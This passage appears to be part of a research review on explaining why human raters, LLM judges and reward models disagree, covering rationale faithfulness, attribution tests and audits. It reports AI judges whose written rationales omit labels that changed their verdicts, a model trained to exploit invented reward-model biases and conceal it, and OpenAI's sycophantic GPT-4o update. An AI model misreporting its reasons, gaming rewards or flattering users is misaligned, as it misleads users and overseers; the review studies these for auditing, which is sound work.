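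Vasava and Jiang infer two stages from these effects. Up to about layer 15, the judge detects the error, and attention carries information about it to the final position in the prompt, just before the rating. Above layer 15, the MLPs turn this information into a rating. To see when the rating forms, they converted each layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. Almost no probability went to any rating before layer 22, and the rating emerged around layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The depths were the same for a second set of news summaries.

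The account fits Themis better than Prometheus. In Prometheus, attention at the final position also had effects around layers 20 and 30, well into the supposed second stage. The last layer's effect also opposed the rating that earlier layers had built up.

Much of the process is also not specific to judging. Llama 3 8B, the model from which Themis was made, moved information to the final position in the same layers and formed its rating at layer 28. Training it as a judge caused the rating to form two layers earlier and reduced the lower MLPs' direct influence at the final position from 0.056 to 0.010, which made the two stages more distinct.

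Vasava and Jiang locate where an error affects the rating, but the replacements don't show what the model calculates there. Their conclusion that attention compares the summary with the article is an interpretation. They didn't test length or formatting, so their results don't explain the biases that other studies found in judges. They also kept only summaries whose rating changed when GPT-4o added the error, so they can't explain why other errors didn't affect the ratings. Those are the errors on which a judge is most likely to disagree with a careful human reader.

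## Reasons given by raters and by judges

The most direct way to explain why a judge disagreed with a person would be to ask both for their reasons. Some preference datasets include raters' written explanations, and LLM judges usually write a few sentences with each verdict. But these reasons explain a disagreement only if they include the factors that affected the two choices.

### What people can report about their choices

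In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused their choices, so they infer a plausible cause. Their report is then accurate only when the plausible cause is also the real one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts one of their experiments, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, raters' explanations should be more reliable for factors people expect to matter, such as accuracy, than for factors like position.

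Wu tested this kind of misreporting on people who compare AI responses. Fifty raters each judged 20 pairs and explained some of their choices. In four of the 20 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Raters did not point out the swap in 91% of these trials. One rater chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

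The true rate of unnoticed swaps may be lower than 91%, because 40% of the raters showed some awareness of the manipulation and may have noticed swaps without objecting. Many raters may also have had weak preferences, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels on just 56.1% of pairs. The experiment shows that people can write a convincing explanation for a choice they never made, but not how often their ordinary explanations are wrong.

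### Matching factors to written explanations

Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices. Movva and colleagues used these explanations to check the factors that WIMHF had found without using them. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the rater's explanation matched any of the four factors active in that pair. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive factors.

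The 33.3% shows that the matching was loose. If active factors also match by chance a third of the time, about 41% of the explanations matched for a reason other than chance, since 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.333 ≈ 0.604. This is good evidence that the factors describe differences that raters notice and write about.

It is much weaker evidence that those differences caused the choices. Suppose a rater picks the response on the right out of habit, looks for a difference that would justify the choice, and writes that the response gave practical steps. If the factor for practical steps is active, the explanation counts as a match. Comparing active factors with inactive ones can't rule this out, because the inactive factors describe differences that the pair mostly lacks. A stricter test would compare active factors that strongly predict people's choices with active factors that don't. If the explanations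 are accurate, the strong predictors should match the explanations more often.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their factors may not cause people's choices, but point out that a model can learn a factor either way. Causation matters more to someone deciding whether the model should have learned the factor.

### Reasons inferred by a language model

Most preference datasets contain no explanations, so some researchers have used a language model to generate possible ones. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used 18,319 Chatbot Arena comparisons, all in English, with a single user message and a clear winner. Given both responses and the human choice, GPT-4o listed preferences that could explain the choice. This produced 4,469 distinct phrases, such as "single-line lambda function" or "effective hook".

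GPT-4o then grouped the phrases into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. A comparison could fall into several categories, and the most common were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

The 21 categories contain more than 89% of the 4,469 phrases. Counting phrases does not measure how much individuals differ, although the abstract presents this percentage as the share of "preference variation across individuals". Broad categories also make high coverage easy to reach, and clarity alone contains 474 phrases.

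To check the categories, the researchers surveyed 50 people. Each person saw 20 of the comparisons and was told which response an earlier user had preferred. They could tick any of six reasons, including the one GPT-4o had generated for that comparison, reasons taken from other comparisons, and "other reason(s)". They ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real human preferences.

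The survey doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because participants were explaining other people's choices. Their answers show which reasons seem plausible, and Nisbett and Wilson argued that a plausible reason may not be the cause of a choice. Ticking a reason from a list is also easier than thinking of one, so the 8.35% probably understates how many people would have given a different reason unprompted.

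Categories this broad would explain few disagreements between raters and judges, even if they were accurate. A rater and a judge can choose opposite responses and both give greater clarity as the reason.

### Judges that leave out what changed their verdict

Sun and colleagues used the judges' written explanations to interpret the gap between users and judges on DSArena. Such explanations, often called rationales, may not name the real cause of a verdict. Researchers can test this more easily with judges than with people by adding something irrelevant to the prompt, seeing whether the verdict changes, and checking whether the rationale mentions the addition.

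*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) labelled one response in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. On answers to factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first response 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950. None of the rationales from GPT-4o or the other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mentioned the labels.

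*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested six judges and more kinds of label. The table shows the results for 100 pairs of short stories, with labels for the date and for whether the author was educated.

| Judge | Shift towards 2025 (points) | Rationales mentioning the date | Shift towards "educated" (points) | Rationales mentioning education |
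|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The percentages cover all rationales, including those for verdicts that the label did not affect, so even a perfectly candid judge would score below 100%. But this does not fully explain how low they are. Qwen3's 74-point shift means that at least 74 of the 100 pairs got a different verdict when the labels were swapped. The labels must have changed at least one of the two verdicts in each of those pairs, so they affected at least 37% of all verdicts. Only 13% of the rationales mentioned education, so at least about two-thirds of the affected verdicts had rationales that did not mention it.

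A judge's mention of a label is also poor evidence that the label affected its choice. On the factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales and Gemma in 25%, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted Qwen3's choices by only 3 points and Gemma's by 0.

The prompt may have encouraged these omissions. It required the verdict first, then a brief explanation of "why this response is better", judged on correctness and clarity. A date label is not a reason why a story is better, so a judge following the instructions might leave it out. The explanation also came too late to affect the verdict. All six judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models that reason at length before deciding may give a fuller account of what influenced them.

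Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether collecting evidence first makes a judge harder to sway. Five small open models compared two paraphrases of the same summary, with false labels attributing one to a language model and the other to older software. With an ordinary prompt, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when the researchers revealed the correct labels. In a second version, the models had to write notes with quotations, score each summary from the notes alone, and only then decide. With this version, they changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

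The evidence-first judges gave better verdicts as well as more stable ones. They called 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs a tie, which is sensible for two paraphrases, while the ordinary judges almost never did.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their formula, a change that large would mean that the embeddings of the two explanations point in roughly opposite directions, which is implausible for two explanations of the same comparison. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

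The explanations judges give afterwards can also be unreliable. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. But when its first reply contained only the verdict, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. It had apparently been relying on the reasoning in its earlier reply to work out what it preferred.

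### Comparing a judge's reasons with a person's

Another approach is to check whether judges give the same reasons as people. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to split experts' written explanations into separate points. Each judge then listed five reasons for its verdict, and another model counted how many of the expert's points those reasons included.

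In one comparison, a user asked for short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the expert preferred. o3 pointed out that the other response broke the limit and left out the game's name, and it matched three of the expert's four points. o3-mini matched none of them. It praised the preferred response for its emoji and for having "Under 100 Characters" in its heading, without checking the length.

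Over the whole dataset, o3-mini agreed with the experts' choices about as often as o3 but matched almost 50% fewer of their points. The best of the 19 models matched only about 40%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much two experts' reasons would overlap. A high score would also not prove that the stated reasons caused the verdict, because the method compares written explanations without changing the responses being judged.

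### Training judges to write better rationales

Writing a rationale can make a judge more accurate even if the rationale doesn't give the real reason for the verdict. A judge that works through the arithmetic before deciding will catch more wrong answers. But when both answers are correct, the same judge might pick one because it is labelled 2025 and write that it is better organised. Comparing verdicts with human choices is enough to test the judge's accuracy, but checking whether the stated reason affected the verdict requires changing the factor named in the rationale and running the judge again.

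Training has mostly aimed at accuracy. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, Con-J. A language model writes several judgments of each pair, each with a rationale and a verdict, and DPO then trains it to favour the judgments whose verdict matches the human choice. On creative writing, Con-J matched 72.4% of human choices, and an ordinary reward model trained on the same data matched 69.4%. On maths and code, the two were nearly equal.

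Training with rationales also made Con-J somewhat less susceptible to bias. Ye and colleagues planted a preference for certain formatting or for repetitive text in the maths training data, then reversed it in the test data. Con-J did better than a version trained without rationales once the bias affected more than about 20% of the training pairs for formatting, or 33% for repetition. On the unaltered test data, the two versions performed about equally.

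Con-J's training rewarded a rationale only when the verdict that came with it was right. As Con-J was trained on more data, GPT-4o rated Con-J's rationales as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. In one example, the question was how many metres of line soldiers must lay per day. Con-J chose the correct answer, 475, over the wrong one, 700, but wrote in its rationale that both were correct and compared their presentation.

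Later methods also reward the rationale. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied a reward for the correct verdict by a reward for matching the experts' reasons. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 82.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% when they rewarded only the verdict. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model's verdicts were inconsistent with its reasoning. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses that inconsistency by scoring whether a rationale supports its verdict, without needing a human explanation for comparison. *R-Align* (2026) checks rationales against reference judgments.

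Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, divide the work between two small models. A large "teacher" model first assesses each response on several criteria, such as accuracy and coverage for a summary. One small model, the explainer, learns to imitate these assessments. The other, the rater, reads the response and its explanation and learns to predict the human rating. The explainer then trains further with the reward

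log P(human rating | prompt, response, explanation)

where P is the probability that the rater gives to the rating the person chose. If one explanation leads the rater to give that rating a 40% chance and another leads it to give 60%, the rewards are −0.92 and −0.51, so the explainer learns to write more like the second.

The table shows how well each method's ratings correlated with people's (Spearman's rho).

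| Task | Teacher | Small model without explanations | With imitated explanations | With rewarded explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of news summaries | 0.439 | 0.246 | 0.464 | 0.480 |
| Success in eliciting harmful instructions | 0.642 | 0.672 | 0.665 | 0.709 |
| Readers' ratings of books | 0.199 | 0.286 | 0.251 | 0.346 |
| Quality of generated images | 0.257 | 0.199 | 0.287 | 0.315 |

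Rewarded explanations were clearly better than no explanations on all four tasks. Imitated explanations were slightly worse than none on harmful instructions and clearly worse on books, so the teacher's explanations were not helpful in themselves. The advantage of rewarded explanations over the teacher is uncertain for images, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.006 to 0.122.

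Ghari and colleagues also had another language model check whether the explanations for the three text tasks were specific, relevant and informative. It accepted 84.6% to 99.9% of the rewarded explanations, and its acceptance rate for the imitated ones was within 0.9 points of that on every task. The extra training therefore made the explanations much more useful to the rater, but not noticeably better by the standards a reader would apply. For summaries, the explanations also include scores, so the training may have improved the scores more than the reasons.

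## Testing whether an attribution is right

A false explanation can sound as convincing as a true one, as the judges' rationales showed. Researchers can test an attribution in five ways that don't depend on how plausible it sounds.

Researchers can test whether a factor explains a disagreement by using it to predict choices that were held out when the factor was identified. A fidelity test measures whether the written description of the factor picks out the responses that show it. In an intervention, researchers change the factor, in the text or inside the model, and check whether the score changes as the attribution predicts.

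Researchers can use a planted bias to test the attribution method rather than a single finding. They build a known preference into an evaluator and check whether the method detects it. They can also check whether a finding is stable by repeating the analysis with another random seed, sample or method, since a factor that appears in only one run may be an artifact of that run.

The table shows the results for the main methods. A dash marks a gap.

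| Method | Predicts unseen choices | Fidelity | Intervention | Planted bias | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROFILE | — | Two sets of labels checked, 86% and 92% correct | — | — | — |
| Bridge | Small improvement | — | — | Exact in an easy test, misattributed in a harder one | — |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Yes, with a strong model | — | — | Tested on synthetic choices | — |
| WIMHF | 67% of a reward model's gain over guessing | 19.6 of 32 features pass | — | — | Example pairs only |
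| RATE | — | — | Yes | Passed | — |
| Evolutionary search | — | Language model checked the edits | 10 of 17 candidates pass | First step only | Two of three rewriting models must agree |
| RewardExplainer | — | 82–92% fit the preferred response | 38–48% pass in both directions | — | Similar gains with three seeds |
| SARM | Yes | Low (0.06–0.16) | Removing a feature flips about 1% of choices | — | — |

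No method has a result for all five tests. WIMHF predicts human choices fairly well, but Movva and colleagues did not test whether its factors cause those choices. RATE and the evolutionary search measure effects on the score, but not how many ordinary choices those effects explain.

He and colleagues tell RewardExplainer's explainer which response scored higher before it writes, so their results don't show whether its explanations can predict the outcome. An explanation that fits the higher-scoring response still describes a real difference between the responses.

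People rarely check the descriptions of features. Movva and colleagues asked three outside machine learning researchers to rate 47 features that predicted human choices. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. But the researchers rated how clear and useful each description was, so a clear but inaccurate description could still get a high rating.

### When headings and length occur together

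An attribution can predict choices and still name the wrong factor. In an invented example, raters compare 1,000 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response has headings and one is 100 words longer. The raters ignore headings and choose the longer response 70% of the time.

| | Pairs | Wins for the response with headings |
|---|---|---|
| Headings on the longer response | 800 | 560 |
| Headings on the shorter response | 200 | 60 |

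The response with headings wins 620 of 1,000 comparisons. A regression with headings as its only factor therefore gives a win-rate difference of 24 points (62% against 38%), even though the entire difference is due to length. The regression would still predict new choices from the same source better than chance.

A joint regression gives headings a weight h and length a weight l. In the 800 pairs, headings and length point the same way, so h + l = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. In the other 200, they point in opposite directions, so h − l = −0.85. The solution is h = 0 and l = 0.85, which is correct.

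This is possible only because the shorter response had headings in 200 pairs. If there were just 20 such pairs and the response with headings won 6 of them, the 95% interval for its win rate would run from roughly 10% to 50%, and the weight for headings could be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.4.

Real preference data has the same problem. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) estimated the effects of 24 features on 15,000 human choices from HH-RLHF. Explicit and implicit agreement with the user were the only two features whose estimated effects had a negative correlation stronger than 0.3, so when the estimate for one is higher, the estimate for the other tends to be lower. The paper warns that the separate estimates may be unreliable.

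Rewriting a response to change one factor avoids the need to find pairs in which the factors happen to differ. Suppose a reward model has learned the raters' preference and adds 0.85 points per 100 words. Adding only headings leaves the score unchanged. If the rewriter also adds 20 words of introduction under the headings, the score rises by 0.17, and the effect of length is again wrongly attributed to headings. Comparing this version with a second rewrite that removes the headings won't fix the error if the second rewrite also deletes those 20 words.

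The joint regression could also be wrong about length. Raters may want answers that cover more of the question, which longer answers usually do. Coverage isn't in the regression, so length still gets 0.85. If coverage is what raters want, they would not prefer a padded version of an answer that covers nothing new over the original.

### Language models checking language models

For the sycophancy study, Claude 2 proposed the features and GPT-4 labeled which response showed each one, but people chose between the responses. In some later studies, language models also edit the responses, check the edits and replace the human raters. The tests can then be circular, because no check will catch an error that the models share.

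In PROFILE, GPT-4o sometimes marked a summary's formality as mismatched when the real problem was an inaccuracy. If GPT-4o also had to correct the formality, it might correct the facts as well. The score would then rise, and GPT-4o would confirm that formality had improved, so the wrong attribution would pass both an intervention test and a check of the edit.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy reduced this risk by using three rewriting models from different companies, but their checks still relied on language models. GPT-5 mini, one of the three rewriters, judged whether the factor was present after the edit. It found the factor in 92% to 100% of rewritten responses for 16 of the 17 candidates, and in 77% for the other. It also scored each edit on whether anything else had changed, and gave most edits, including its own, 9 or 10 out of 10. In a further check, one language model guessed the factor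 from the original and edited responses, and another judged whether the guess was right.

How much this matters depends on the factor. Anyone can count triple spaces, and Ravuru and Srivastava define every factor in UNMASK as code, so the count doesn't depend on how a model reads a description. It is harder to tell without asking people whether a reply treats vigilance as "responsible skepticism".

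Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a stand-in judge raises a separate problem. The search looks for factors that the reward model rates favorably and Claude rates unfavorably, so it finds differences between two models. Wang and colleagues point out that the same set-up can compare any two models, even if neither is better than the other. People may agree with the reward model where the two differ, in which case the search has found a bias in the judge.

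The search also misses any bias that the judge shares. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges choose sycophantic answers more often than people do. If a reward model had the same preference, the search would discard sycophancy as a candidate because the judge also prefers sycophantic answers.

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable and aligned. Another judge may give similar results, since the three judges that Wedgwood and colleagues studied agreed with one another much more often than with people. For the same reason, repeating the search with a second judge is a poor substitute for asking people. Wang and colleagues removed candidates that they thought people wouldn't dislike and printed examples for readers to assess, but they collected no ratings from independent people.

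A direct check would be fairly small. Asking people to choose between the two versions in 100 edited pairs for each of the ten confirmed biases would take 1,000 choices. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per choice, that would cost at least $1,000. If people chose the version with the factor in 35 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval would be about 26% to 44%. Because that whole range is below 50%, we could conclude that people dislike the factor on average.

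### Finding the same features again

Methods based on sparse autoencoders have another source of error, because retraining the same autoencoder can produce different features. Movva and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF by training with a second random seed and, separately, with a different embedding model. They matched each feature to the feature in the other run whose description was most similar, and report that the matches are generally very close.

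As evidence, the paper prints five matched pairs for each comparison, but it doesn't report how many of the 32 features had a good match. In the seed comparison, three of the five pairs concern replies that ask questions or stay vague instead of answering, and the other two concern refusing harmful requests. With so many related features, the nearest description will often look similar even if the two features are active on different responses. Comparing the features' values on the same response pairs would be a stricter test.

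Movva and colleagues give firmer evidence for their estimates of how much raters differ. They split the raters into two halves, estimated the spread of preferences for 31 features in each half, and found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two sets of estimates.

Larger autoencoders can be much less stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of language model activations and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. They matched features one to one and counted a match as strict only when the two features were closely aligned. For one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features had a strict match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the one trained on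 500 million.

Good descriptions didn't indicate stable features either. In several settings, descriptions predicted feature activity better for the autoencoders trained on less data. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the features that changed between seeds carried little predictive information, so the strongest factors may be more reliable than these percentages suggest. WIMHF uses a similar type of autoencoder but with 32 features instead of thousands, which may make it more stable, and measuring its match rate would settle the question.

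A feature can also be stable and well described but miss many of the cases it should cover. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. They applied this test to an autoencoder with about a million features. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

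In a blind test, people rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from texts that did activate it, compared with 83% for real activating texts, so the new texts did not cause the failures. One known cause is that a specific feature can displace a general one, so a "math" feature stays off when an "algebra" feature is on. Average sensitivity was lower in wider autoencoders. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, so their sample may favour simple features.

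WIMHF's fidelity test can't detect missed cases, because it uses only pairs in which the feature is active. Suppose 1,000 pairs contain a refusal and the refusal feature is active in 600 of them. Both the fidelity and the win-rate difference are calculated from those 600. If the other 400 are polite, partial refusals that people barely mind, the result overstates how much people dislike refusals in general. Movva and colleagues avoided this problem for the 12 factors they compared across datasets by having a language model label every pair, but this method depends on the model's labels.

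### A testbed with 52 invented biases

The studies above planted a few simple biases. A much larger set exists, although its creators designed it for auditing AI assistants. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents that describe 52 biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and penalise semicolons in JavaScript.

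Next, they sampled several responses to each prompt and scored each response by how many of the applicable biases it exploited. They used DPO to train the model towards the two highest-scoring responses and away from the two lowest. They left five biases out of this stage, but the model began to exploit those more often too, so it had learned something more general than the specific biases it was trained on. Further training taught it to hide what it was doing.

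An automated interviewer rarely got the model to mention reward-model biases, and having the model write the user's side of the conversation or complete a text about "the assistant" worked no better. An existing sparse autoencoder had one feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases, but it was also active on chemistry and technology text. Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

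Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Diff Mining* by comparing the model with the version from before this training. Their method runs both on ordinary text and counts how often the trained model gives each token a higher probability than the original does. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the 52 biases, and included "chocolate" and "Kotlin". On Spanish and multilingual text, they included colour words, which match one of the five biases left out of the DPO stage.

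These tokens suggest where to look for a bias but don't identify it. The bias behind "Kotlin" is a penalty for nullable types in Kotlin code, and you can't tell either the types or the penalty from the token alone. Kocher and colleagues also need the original model for comparison.

Because the testbed's biases are known, researchers can measure how many a method finds, which is difficult with a real reward model. They can't use it to test whether a method explains a reward model correctly, because the biases are in an assistant's beliefs and habits, and no reward model has them. The released training data might be more useful for that. The number of biases each response exploited decided which response in a pair won, so researchers could run a method like WIMHF on those pairs and count how many of the 46 biases used in training it recovers. With only 32 features, WIMHF could not give each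 bias its own feature.

### Where the methods agree on length, formatting and refusal

An attribution is more credible when several methods with different weaknesses support it than when only one does. For length, the studies that include people seem to conflict mainly because they measure different things. Bridge and the Chatbot Arena votes concern longer answers that often contain more information, Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting experiment concerns padding, and Oh and colleagues' results come from summaries.

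The findings on reward models are harder to reconcile. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested tended to prefer padded answers, while four recent ones in *One Bias After Another* gave correct maths answers lower scores when they were padded. The two studies used different models and prompts, though both tested the effect by editing responses rather than relying on correlations. Even in the labels of *RewardBench 2*, the relationship with length varies between subsets. Ravuru and Srivastava found that long responses were more likely to be rejected in the Focus subset, but they link the effect of length in the Ties subset (an odds ratio of 2.0) to the familiar correlation between length and reward. Saying that a reward model "has a length bias" therefore means little without specifying the kind of prompt and the kind of length.

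There is more agreement on formatting. WIMHF found that people preferred structured responses across datasets. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points. People and reward models also preferred structured answers in the rewriting experiment of Bharadwaj and colleagues, though the printed prompt leaves some doubt about that result. However, Wang and colleagues found that one reward model's preference for lists depended on the topic.

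The size of the effect is less certain, even on Chatbot Arena. WIMHF estimates that the response with more formatting wins about 60% of the time at equal length. The LMSYS weights for lists, headers and bold text add up to only 0.074, so a lead of one unit on all three would raise an even chance of winning to about 52%. The two analyses use different units, data and regressions. LMSYS also estimates each model's strength, and that estimate can include the benefit of a format the model nearly always uses. WIMHF tests one feature at a time, so its estimate for formatting may include the effects of other things that good answers have in common.

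Whether people prefer refusals depends on the request. Chatbot Arena users penalised refusals even of toxic requests, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred them when the request was violent or illegal. But expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered a response's win rate by 14 points on HH-RLHF, as did declining to give an opinion on controversial topics in PRISM. A single "refusal" factor would average over all these effects.

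Nearly all of this evidence on refusal is correlational, because replacing a refusal with an answer also adds new content, which may be good, bad or dangerous. An experiment could keep the refusal fixed and change the request, for example by using "I can't help with that" as the response to both a question about household bleach and one about making a poison gas. Comparing how much lower people, judges and reward models score the refusal when the question is harmless would show which of them penalize unnecessary refusals most.

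## Using attributions to audit and repair preference models

OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which its reward signals gave ChatGPT an unintended habit. In both, staff traced the cause only after the habit had reached users.

### Flattery and goblins

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It presents this as an early assessment and describes no experiment that separates the effects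 of the changes.

A small change in how the signals are weighted might be enough to make training encourage flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal subtracts 0.5 points for flattery and the thumbs signal adds 1.5. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total reward and the thumbs signal 20%, flattery changes the total by −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1. If the shares shift to 70% and 30%, the change is −0.35 + 0.45 = +0.1, so flattery now raises the reward.

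Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

A factor-level audit could probably have caught this. Researchers had been studying sycophancy for years, so it would have been on any fixed list of factors to test. OpenAI could have edited ordinary answers to agree more with the user and compared how the old and new rewards scored them. An agreement rate would not have helped, because the users in the trial preferred the sycophantic model too.

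The second habit was mentioning goblins and gremlins. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a check for verbal tics found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, but the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the mentions clustered in an optional personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest.

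OpenAI then compared answers to the same training task with and without the two words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with the words in 76.2% of the datasets. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the Nerdy prompt was absent as when it was present. According to OpenAI, the habit spread because later training data included answers the model had written that contained the words.

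The comparison of answers shows only a correlation. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Isolating the word's effect would require replacing "goblin" with a duller noun and scoring the answer again. This matters for the repair because a reward for playfulness could produce a different verbal tic after "goblin" is removed.

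No fixed list would have included goblins, and a method with 32 features might not use one for a rare word. Comparing word frequencies before and after training is better suited to finding such a habit, and OpenAI's count found it in November. Finding the cause took longer because nobody had yet compared reward scores for answers with and without the word.

### The order of an audit

An audit starts with choosing prompts. Auditors should sample each personality and each type of request separately, because a random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT responses would have contained about 25 from the Nerdy personality, too few to study. The responses to each prompt also need to vary.

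Next, auditors look for factors. A fixed list covers familiar ones, such as length and sycophancy, and an automated search can add others. If the audit concerns an update, comparing the old and new models' responses will show what changed, including changes no one suspected.

The candidates are only correlations, so the third step is to edit responses and score them again. Auditors should test each reward signal separately and then the weighted total, because the GPT-4o changes had each looked harmless individually. They should also read some of the edited pairs.

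Then someone has to decide which of the confirmed factors are undesirable. Showing people both versions of a response gives evidence about what they prefer, but the decision may also depend on accuracy or on harm to others.

A repair can change the preference data, the judge's instructions, the reward model or the assistant. OpenAI made several of these changes to stop its models from mentioning goblins so often. It retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to suppress the habit in its coding tool, Codex, without removing it from the model. The instruction, quoted by Willison (2026), is never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they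 are clearly relevant.

Finally, auditors repeat the tests on new prompts. They also need to train an assistant on the repaired reward, or at least use the reward to select responses, and examine the resulting responses.

### Changing the labels

Movva and colleagues repaired preference data from Chatbot Arena, where users had penalised refusals even when the request was toxic. They swapped the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which WIMHF's refusal feature was strongest, making the refusal the preferred response. They then trained a small reward model on the altered data.

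Swapping 1,000 pairs raised accuracy on the safety subset of *RewardBench 2* from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would give 25%, so training on the original data had made the reward model choose unsafe responses much more often than chance. Scores for other abilities, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

This small change had a large effect, though the repaired model still failed more than half of the safety questions. Swapping labels is a stronger step than deleting the pairs because it teaches the opposite preference instead of removing the evidence for the old one. A reward model trained this way might also come to favour refusals of harmless requests, which needs to be tested separately.

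Movva and colleagues also recalculated the Chatbot Arena leaderboard with the swapped labels. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points. A 50-point gap means the higher-rated model wins 57% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. These shifts show how much the ranking depends on votes about harmful requests, but not whether the original votes were wrong.

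### Telling a judge what to weigh

Developers can try changing an LLM judge's prompt. Oh and colleagues used their PROFILE scores to find a factor that a judge and people weighed very differently, then added the factor's name and definition to the judge's instructions. For comparison, they also tried guidance about a randomly chosen factor. Each judge compared 200 pairs of summaries.

| Judge | No guidance | Random factor | Mismatched factor |
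|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2.5 | 52.9% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| Mixtral | 65.1% | 64.4% | 66.4% |

Oh and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the rates alone don't support that. For two independent samples of 200, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so Tulu's gain of 4.9 points is only about one standard error.

Testing both prompts on the same pairs can make the comparison more precise, depending on how many verdicts changed. Tulu's gain amounts to about ten pairs. If the guidance corrected 15 verdicts and made 5 others wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If it corrected 25 and made 15 wrong, that probability would be about 15%. Mixtral's gain is smaller, at 1.3 points.

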